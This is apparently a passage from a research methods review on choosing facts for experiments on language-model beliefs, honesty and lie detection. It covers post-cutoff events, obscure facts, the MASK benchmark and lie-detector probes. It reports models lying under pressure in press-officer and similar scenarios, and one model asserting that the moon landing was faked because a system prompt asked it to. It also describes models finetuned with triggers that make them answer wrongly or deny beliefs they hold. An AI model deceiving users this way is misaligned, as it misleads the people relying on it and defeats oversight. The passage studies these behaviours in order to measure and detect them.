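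Numbers can be predictable too. In the financial data, picking the value closest to the previous month's would have correctly answered 47% of the numerical questions, and always answering "unchanged" would have been right for about 78% of the interest-rate outcomes. When Qian and colleagues measured knowledge, they left out the first group of questions and gave equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Guessing would then score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 33% on facts from after its knowledge cutoff, perhaps because it extrapolated trends.

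A model may have read forecasts of an event that happened after its training cutoff. Users of the prediction site Manifold Markets began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many explained their reasoning. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, excludes a question for any model whose cutoff came after the question opened, even if the outcome came after the cutoff.

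Newsworthy events create a different problem because they are often surprising. Few people in 2023, for example, would have predicted that the Assad regime would fall the following year. This is why the unmodified model already favored many of Slocum and colleagues' false versions of events.

Choosing events this way also mixes up truth with surprise. If every true statement reports an upheaval and every false one reports that things stayed the same, an apparent effect of truth may be an effect of plausibility. Including some false statements that report upheavals and some true ones that report no change would separate the two. The statements about Odinga and Youssouf avoid the problem because each names a winner of the same election, though the model may still be biased toward the more familiar name.

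Writing questions from news reports after the event can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set, Daily Oracle. One question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that a news report exists.

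### When the model declines to answer

Assistants often decline to discuss events after their cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about their post-cutoff facts, the model declined about 50% of the time before finetuning and about 20% after. They excluded these responses from the belief rates, so the rates before and after finetuning come from different sets of answers.

The table shows how this can distort a comparison. It uses the same refusal rates for 100 questions, with made-up numbers for the answers.

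| | Untouched model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 50 | 20 |
| Answer fits the false version | 35 | 64 |
| Answer fits the true version | 15 | 16 |
| Belief rate among answers given | 35/50 = 70% | 64/80 = 80% |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 35% | 64% |

The belief rate rises by 10 percentage points and the share of all questions that get the false answer rises by 29, but neither number clearly measures the effect of training on belief. Suppose the model answers the 50 questions it answered before training the same way. The whole change then comes from 30 questions it used to decline, 29 of which now get the false answer. The model may have learned that answer from the training documents, or it may have already favored it and training only made it more willing to answer.

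If the untouched model had answered every question, its belief rate could have been anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on how it answered the 50 it declined. The same calculation for the trained model gives a range of 64% to 84%. The change in belief rate could therefore be anything from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of 49.

A model that refuses to answer may still have an answer. Qian and colleagues offered each possible value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as the best guess of someone who doesn't. Options like these let an experimenter record which value the model prefers even when it says it doesn't know. For the period that GPT-5 knew about, it chose a "don't know" option for 46% of the facts. When the researchers asked about those same facts without mentioning knowledge, it picked the right value 75% of the time.

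Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, and Llama 3.3 70B declined 96% of questions about events after September 2023. That is nearly twice its rate in the belief experiment, although the questions were different too. Other models' refusal rates after the last drop in scores ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusals can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as comparisons before and after training, so researchers should publish the refusal rate beside every belief rate.

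### When facts expire

Whether a fact is post-cutoff depends on the model. The claim that the Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 contradicts nothing in Llama 3.3 70B's training data, but it is a counterfactual fact for a model trained on news from 2025. A team that repeats the experiment with a newer model might find a lower belief rate and wrongly conclude that newer models resist false beliefs better, when the rate fell because the training data covered the event. The 2024 Wikipedia articles that Zhao and colleagues used have the same problem.

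Telling a newer model to ignore what it knows doesn't make the facts usable again. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that a model can avoid mentioning later events in its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from knowing about them.

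Some developers train models only on text from before a fixed date, so later events remain new to them. Qian and colleagues tested 11 such models, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they were too weak for a useful comparison.

Experiments on several models are harder still, because the models' knowledge ends at different times. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven companies on their memory of past economic outcomes. The measured cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. Jia reported no cutoff for three small models because they were only guessing.

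An experimenter can test every model on events from after the newest model's release, but this may leave only a few months of news to choose from. Jia instead adjusts the test period for a model whose knowledge extends into it. This provides more events, but some models are then tested on different events, which may be more or less plausible.

#### Web search and system prompts

A model with web access can look up events that happened after its training cutoff. Slocum and colleagues simulated this with a fictional search tool that returned a full description of either the true or the false version of a fact. The true description greatly reduced belief in the implanted facts. But the false description also led a model with no implanted facts to accept most kinds of false fact, even when it had learned the truth. The test therefore measured how readily models follow search results more than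 how firmly they hold a belief.

Restricting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated from January to September of that year. One result had a January date but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

System prompts can reveal later events too. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. The safest approach is to turn search off and use a version of the model that lets the experimenter write the whole prompt.

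### Benchmarks with fresh questions

Forecasting questions expire too, so several teams keep adding new ones. *OracleProto* (2026) describes their methods. ForecastBench and FutureX collect questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, while Daily Oracle generates questions from each day's news. BTF saves web pages in advance so researchers can repeat a test with the same search results, and it updates its list of usable questions as models' cutoffs move forward.

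These benchmarks are a useful source of recent events, but their results mostly measure forecasting rather than belief. *WorldReasoner* reports accuracy by the date each question opened, and finds that accuracy drops after a model's cutoff. It treats tests without outside information as the clearest check for memorised answers, since a model that does better on older questions in those tests must be using what it learned in training. *HindsightBench* covers the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, and Jia updates this period on a rolling basis. Pęzik and colleagues also plan to repeat their tests regularly, and they publish refusal rates and the dates when each model's scores drop.

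A belief experiment could use events that haven't happened yet. The experimenter would implant one possible outcome in one copy of the model and the other outcome in a second copy, then finish testing before the event. The training data could include forecasts, but neither it nor a web search could contain the result. The experimenter also wouldn't know which outcome was true, so they couldn't write easier questions for the true one.

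## Using obscure true facts

Training a model on an obscure true fact, such as Amara Essy's term as interim chair of the African Union Commission in 2002, adds to its knowledge without contradicting anything it has learned. Because the fact is true, an experimenter can also look up what follows from it, for instance that the interim chair in 2002 had previously been foreign minister of Ivory Coast.

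Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) decided against using made-up facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* New information is usually about a subject the model already knows something about, and a model knows nothing about an invented person. Teaching it something false about a real person, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, replaces knowledge instead of adding to it. True facts can also serve as controls for false ones, as in Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe.

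The drawback is that the model has usually read something about the subject, and the experimenter can rarely tell how much.

### Choosing by popularity and frequency

One early way to find obscure facts was to look for subjects with few Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used facts from Wikidata for 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, to make PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the subjects with the fewest page views. A much smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, got 16% of those 4,000 right, so size helped mainly with popular subjects.

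Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count went from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to above 55%. To test whether the documents caused this, the researchers deleted those relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. People answered questions with few relevant documents more accurately than those with many, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

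These counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. But the counts agreed well between five text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, whereas Nik Khah found a correlation of 0.15 for sentences from novels. An open collection is therefore a better substitute for secret training data for counting pairs of names than for counting sentences from novels. However, most of the questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and agreement over such a wide range doesn't show that the counts can distinguish a fact with two documents from one with five.

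Asking a model to write obscure questions doesn't work well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity to estimate the size of models. About 82% of the questions GPT-5 wrote fell into the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty Li requested. For the harder levels, Li instead chose institutions and places from Wikidata by page views, and computer scientists from publication records by citation count.

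A fact that was obscure to an older model may be familiar to a newer one. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on Li's second-hardest level, and the best models scored 22 to 28% on the hardest. A subject's popularity also affects recall more in some models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular group to 0.39 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's was between 0.06 and 0.08 for all three. An experimenter should therefore test the chosen facts on each model.

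### Sorting facts by repeated questioning

Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model already answered questions about them. They asked each question with 10 prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Most probable answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
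|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

If the researchers had taken only one most probable answer per question, they would have counted all the WeaklyKnown facts and many of the MaybeKnown ones as unknown.

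They then finetuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown facts had almost no effect on test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the Unknown facts, and its test accuracy had fallen.

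The decline was largest when every training fact was Unknown. Test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues call these new errors hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions the model could answer before finetuning. Training on MaybeKnown facts alone caused almost no decline (43.6% to 43.2%).

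A simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model has fitted, and *u* is the same share for Unknown facts. The model has fitted a fact if it gives the training answer. If the set is half known and half Unknown, a model that has fitted only the known half should score about 41% (*k* = 0.5, *u* = 0), and also fitting the Unknown half should lower this to about 36%. In the actual run, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

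### Why new facts damage old ones

The original study used a single model, but the effect has also appeared in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues finetuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the researchers left out the Unknown facts.

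Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. To test their explanation, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model what country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. The model learned both kinds completely. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the codes.

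Names that mixed real fragments with code caused intermediate drops, as the interference explanation predicts. But a model could also learn to guess only when a name looks like a code, which would do little harm to its answers about Milan. The experiment is therefore better evidence that names matter than that a guessing habit plays no part. Experimenters who use random codes as invented names may also miss side effects that realistic names would cause.

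Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points by penalising changes in the model's output relative to an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used biographies and found more damage when the model knew none of the facts of one type, such as birthplaces, than when known and unknown facts of that type were mixed. Anyone training on obscure facts should include some well-known facts of the same type, and keep other well-known facts out of training to measure the damage.

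### Why a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is new

Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown category reliably picks out facts that the model can't produce. After finetuning on other questions, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. But its training data may have included those facts, and it may even have stored them.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave models the article text leading up to a fact, then had them either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if a model usually succeeded at either task. They counted it as known only if the model also usually answered all four further questions, two of them in the reverse direction, without the article.

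Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% without written reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all of four. The comparison between rare and popular subjects is more informative because the same rules applied to both:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited fifth of pages | Most visited fifth of pages |
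|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare subjects and 11.3 for the popular ones. An experimenter who tests a model without reasoning and later lets it reason could mistake the improved recall for new learning. However, even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is about a fairly prominent subject, so these results may not apply to facts that appear only once or twice in the training data.

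*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used even rarer names, which a text search found exactly once in the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. The models answered 54 to 68% of four-option questions about these subjects correctly, with larger models doing better. Guessing should give 25%, but this baseline is probably too low. The models scored 33 to 44% on questions about events after the training data, although the researchers had kept only questions that no model could answer without options, so the options must have contained clues. The text search could also have missed mentions under other names. Even so, the gap between the two sets of scores is large enough to suggest that models often retain something about subjects they have hardly read about.

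#### Recognition comes before recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked how this state arises during training. They finetuned models from four families, in two sizes each, on 150 invented facts, with 10 paraphrases per fact. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce each answer, confirm the right answer, and reject a wrong one. In every family, the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The training loss did not reveal this gap between recognising and producing answers, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

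When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly and levelled off. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact because its training data contained too little about it, or because it learned the fact and later training made it harder to retrieve.

The same pattern appeared in large commercial models, though the researchers could only estimate these models' exposure to a subject from how much people write about it. They tested share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score only 50% of the time, but it confirmed 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The model never did well at both producing and checking lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage.

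Suppose a model can't name the African Union Commission's chair in 2002, but answers "Essy" after finetuning. It may have learned the fact, or it may have already stored the fact and finetuning made it easier to retrieve. To distinguish these, the experimenter should test before finetuning whether the model can pick the right answer from a list with believable wrong ones, varying the order of the options. A model can easily guess one answer right, so the score for the whole set of facts matters more. The experimenter can compare it with the score on similar questions about invented subjects, which shows how well the model can do by guessing. Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve also complicate honesty tests, because a failure to recall can look like a lie.

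### Guessable answers, namesakes and wrong references

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. In PopQA, models did well on questions about countries and sports even when the subject was obscure, because they could use clues in a name or give the most common answer. Li avoided this by asking for exact founding years, which are hard to guess. For computer scientists, Li asked for a research field and one specific item, such as a paper or a co-author, and gave only half credit for the field alone.

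Obscure subjects often share their names with others. An automated check of Li's 1,400 questions flagged 59 about researchers with a namesake and 29 with an ambiguous Wikidata name. Adding a year or country to the question usually solves this, as long as the detail doesn't reveal the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' example of an Unknown fact has the same problem. The expected answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota, but there are also places called Benedict in Kansas, Nebraska and North Dakota. The answer "Minnesota" would also have been marked wrong, because the researchers required an exact match. When they checked 100 answers marked wrong, six were paraphrases of the expected answer and four were more or less specific than it.

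Reference data are also less reliable for obscure subjects. Between 33 and 46% of Li's obscure candidates from Wikidata failed an independent check against the web. Some facts have several right answers, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts of this kind. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer 97.3 to 97.8% of the time, but models gave all the answers much less often. A grader using a reference list with only one of the answers would therefore mark some correct replies as wrong.

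Selecting facts that the model gets wrong increases the proportion with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and the model correctly answers 80% of the other 950 questions. It will be marked wrong on 190 of those 950 and on all 50 with a wrong reference answer. Errors make up 5% of the original list but 21% of the facts selected as unknown (50 of 240). If the model knew the true answer to one of those 50 questions, training it on the reference answer would teach it a falsehood that contradicts what it knew. Experimenters should therefore check the selected facts by hand, even if they have checked a sample of the full list.

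Obscure and famous facts also tend to be about different things. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 71% of questions about the country where something was created were HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of questions about where a person studied. They kept the mix of question types the same in every training set, because otherwise a comparison of known and unknown facts would partly have been a comparison of questions about countries with questions about universities.

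Region and language can cause the same confusion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how recall depends on model size and topic frequency. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 0.90 on one group of topics and 0.43 on another, and found that averages hide differences between regions and languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, also lists cultural and specialist knowledge among models' persistent weaknesses. Comparing Essy with a president of the European Commission would mix the effects of obscurity and region. Comparing him with Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who is better known and also led the African Union Commission, largely avoids this.

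## Choosing facts for honesty tests

If a model names the wrong chair of the African Union Commission for 2002, it may be lying, mistaken or guessing. It is lying if the answer contradicts its own belief, mistaken if it sincerely states a false belief, and guessing if it has no settled belief. The answer can read the same in all three cases, so the experimenter has to know what the model believes about each item before scoring its honesty.

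Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this requirement. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept the statement. They chose scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, and didn't check separately for that intent.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

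MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model about the proposition three times with no pressure to lie. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, also ask two related questions.
2. In a separate conversation, give the model a prompt that creates a reason to answer falsely.
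3. Have a second language model record which answer, if any, each reply commits to.
4. Compare the answer under pressure with the belief. If they differ, count a lie.

A model under pressure may avoid taking a position, or it may answer the neutral questions inconsistently, which means it has no stable belief. MASK records these two outcomes separately and counts neither as a lie. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the model's belief with the truth.

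The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones on 86.4% of 150 examples. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been honest. Its replies matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time.

Among ten leading models in 2025, the lie rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The honesty score counts every result that isn't a lie, so Claude scored about 73%. But no model gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's results must have been evasions or items on which it had no stable belief.

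Items on which a model has no consistent belief also affect comparisons between large and small models. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). They also passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. Lie rates calculated without the no-belief items showed a similar overall pattern, but each model is then scored on a different set of facts.

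More recent models have honesty scores from about 42 to 96% on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses the 500 private examples. Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% when it could reason first. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of results across models, so even Claude Sonnet 4 probably gave plainly honest answers only 60 to 70% of the time. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven newer models fit the original trend, while two were much more honest than the trend predicts.

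The choice of facts can also change a model's score. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When system prompts called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning described these claims as false but "low-harm". The same model might have lied less often if the questions had been about drug recalls.

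### Four questions with opposite scores

Suppose an experimenter asks two models who chaired the African Union Commission in each of four years. The system prompt casts each model as a press officer for an event honoring Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, which gives it a reason to name her every time. Model A knows all four answers. The experimenter has used SDF to make model B believe that Dlamini-Zuma held the post from 2003 to 2020, and B does not know who held it in 2002.

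| Year | True chair | A's belief | A's answer under pressure | B's belief | B's answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Essy | Essy | Dlamini-Zuma | None | Dlamini-Zuma |
| 2005 | Konaré | Konaré | Dlamini-Zuma | Dlamini-Zuma | Dlamini-Zuma |
| 2010 | Ping | Ping | Dlamini-Zuma | Dlamini-Zuma | Dlamini-Zuma |
| 2020 | Faki | Faki | Faki | Dlamini-Zuma | Dlamini-Zuma |

Model A scores 100% for accuracy but 25% for honesty, because it lies three times. Model B scores 0% for accuracy and 100% for honesty, although every answer it gives is false. A test that only compared the answers under pressure with the truth would give A 25% and B 0%, and so wrongly rank B as less honest than A.

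B's answer for 2002 is a guess. MASK counts it as inaccurate but not as a lie, so it improves B's honesty score without being evidence that B is honest. If the prompt instead pushed B to name Faki for 2020, B would be lying by giving the correct answer.

### What each kind of fact contributes

A model's beliefs are clearest on well-known facts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, started from trivia questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They paired each question with one system prompt that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying, each drawn from a set of 64. But a fact can be too obvious for an honesty test. Ren and colleagues left out requests to say, for example, that the moon is made of cheese, because a model may treat them as a joke. A better choice is a fact that the model certainly knows and that someone could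 be harmed by getting wrong.

Obscure facts show whether a test mistakes ignorance for lying. Suppose a model knows nothing about a yes-or-no question and answers at random. If the experimenter asks once without pressure and once with it, the two answers will differ half the time, and each difference will look like a lie. Requiring the model to give the same answer three times without pressure reduces this false alarm rate to 12.5% (a 1 in 4 chance that all three match, then a 1 in 2 chance that the pressured answer differs). If the model must also answer two related questions consistently, and it guesses those too, the rate falls to about 3%.

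A model that always guesses the same way will still pass the consistency check, so the experimenter should also ask the same questions about invented subjects.

This kind of confusion affected a large set of lies that Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They compared neutral and pressured answers, then had GPT-5 review the cases. About 25% of the labels changed. The problem was worst in tests of whether a model changes its answer to agree with someone, because any added hint can make an unsure model switch at random.

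A model with an implanted false belief is sincerely mistaken, so it can be used to test whether a detector picks up lies or falsehoods. If SDF has made a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, a lie detector should flag the model's answer when pressure makes it say 350°F, but not when it says 450°F. A detector of falsehoods would do the reverse. The comparison works only if the model believes the false version. A model trained to assert something it still represents as false is closer to a liar. Cooney and colleagues add a third possibility, that training has taught the model to give the answer reflexively, without any belief about whether it is true.

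For invented facts, the experimenter has to supply the belief. The system prompt does this in 27% of MASK's private examples. In one example that Hopkins and colleagues took from MASK, an invented company called Apex Pharmaceuticals is recalling pills. According to the prompt, the pills may be contaminated, but the model's manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect. MASK doesn't test the model's belief in these cases because the prompt contains the fact. That is reasonable for a plausible recall, but Cooney and colleagues doubt that models fully adopt implausible claims from a prompt. To check whether the model accepts the information, an experimenter could provide it without the manager's wishes and ask about the recall.

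Facts from after a model's training cutoff are harder to use. If a prompt describes an event from that period, the model may reasonably treat the description as news and update its belief, in which case repeating it isn't a lie. Ren and colleagues therefore set their scenarios in years covered by the training data where possible, and avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests". Without such a prompt, a model may still consistently predict one outcome, and the belief check can't distinguish that from knowledge.

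### The facts used to train lie detectors

Many lie detectors are probes trained on short, familiar statements. One common source is Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 true-false dataset, which covers subjects such as science and chemical elements. Marks and Tegmark added statements about which country a city is in and what Spanish words mean. On such lists, truth tends to coincide with familiarity, likelihood and what a helpful assistant would say, so a probe may learn to detect one of those instead of truth.

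Some probes are trained on facts in a way that makes this more likely. Two of the probes that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* were trained only on true science facts. The same facts appeared after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the two classes differed only in the instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character answered about 100 questions. In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the character prompt.

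They also made three sets of questions in which truth conflicted with another property. In the likelihood set, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable. In the compliance set, only the wrong answer was in the requested format. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The third set gave the model a character with a private false belief.

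The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| Training data | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
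| True science facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after questions about cities | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Cities, translations and elements, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its facts are as simple and familiar as those of the older probes. The main difference is that some of its training examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was improbable and violated the instruction. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since its training data separated those properties from truth. The result with characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

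Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special sets but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt. The new probe had the most trouble with fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter's world. Familiar fiction and invented statements also had different effects in the experiments by Dies and colleagues, so a detector that works on one may not work on the other.

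The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's belief agrees with the truth, and usually with common opinion, so a probe that tracked common opinion could pass. To distinguish belief from common opinion, researchers need a model that believes something most people don't. They can create one by implanting a falsehood, as Slocum and colleagues did for their adversarial probe. Testing whether a probe tracks familiarity would also require obscure true statements and well-known false ones.

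A question with only two possible answers is a weaker test, because when the model lies, a probe can find the truth by reading the model's output and reversing it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe on a two-option task scored 0.985, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on concealed ones. The paper also used questions with more than two options, where reversing the output doesn't reveal the answer. "Who chaired the Commission in 2020?" is therefore a better item than "Did Faki chair the Commission in 2020?", if the wrong options are believable.

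A score below chance doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training probes on both obedient and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception are available. It also recommends applying the same probe to all conditions, because retraining it for each one can make a difference between probes look like a change in the model.

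### Testing detectors on different kinds of lie

LIARS' BENCH, which Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks published in 2025, collects lies and honest answers from four open-weight models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of these settings. In one, a user asks whether a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset is correct, and the system prompt instructs the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the researchers had finetuned the models to give wrong answers to questions about a passage whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a male first name.

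For instructed lies, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes wrong answers caused by ignorance. The trigger setting is less certain because, according to Cooney and colleagues, the training may have produced only a reflex.

Existing detectors scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. The benchmark has since become a common reference point. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams built detectors for a leaderboard inspired by it.

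Cooney and colleagues wanted to study lies with better evidence that the model believed something other than what it said. They finetuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to have hidden behaviors, producing 13 models. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Pretraining can't have given a model this belief, so the researchers had to show that finetuning had. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, then tested the model on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of cases and the older one in 60%. An earlier model trained to believe the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

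They then compared detectors on ordinary trivia lies and on these trained lies. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Facts in its training data | Trivia lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
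| Probe on a "Did you lie?" question | Locations of famous cities | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions | School science | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible there.

The drop could come from the new subject matter or from the finetuning. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues took the model without the finetuning and put the instructions about the user's gender in its system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this version, so finetuning probably caused its drop. The other two detectors were near chance even without finetuning. They had been trained on textbook facts and failed on a fact about the user, but the style of lying had also changed, so the result doesn't show that the kind of fact was responsible.

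Training on more varied lies hasn't made detectors reliable on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and finetuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't read ASCII art also worked on deliberate mistakes in chess, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

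Some of the role-play labels may be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model cast as a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role. In that case, the neutral question measured the belief of a different speaker. An experimenter can check for this by asking the factual question again with the role in place but no reason to lie.

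## Matching, controls and statistics in a worked design

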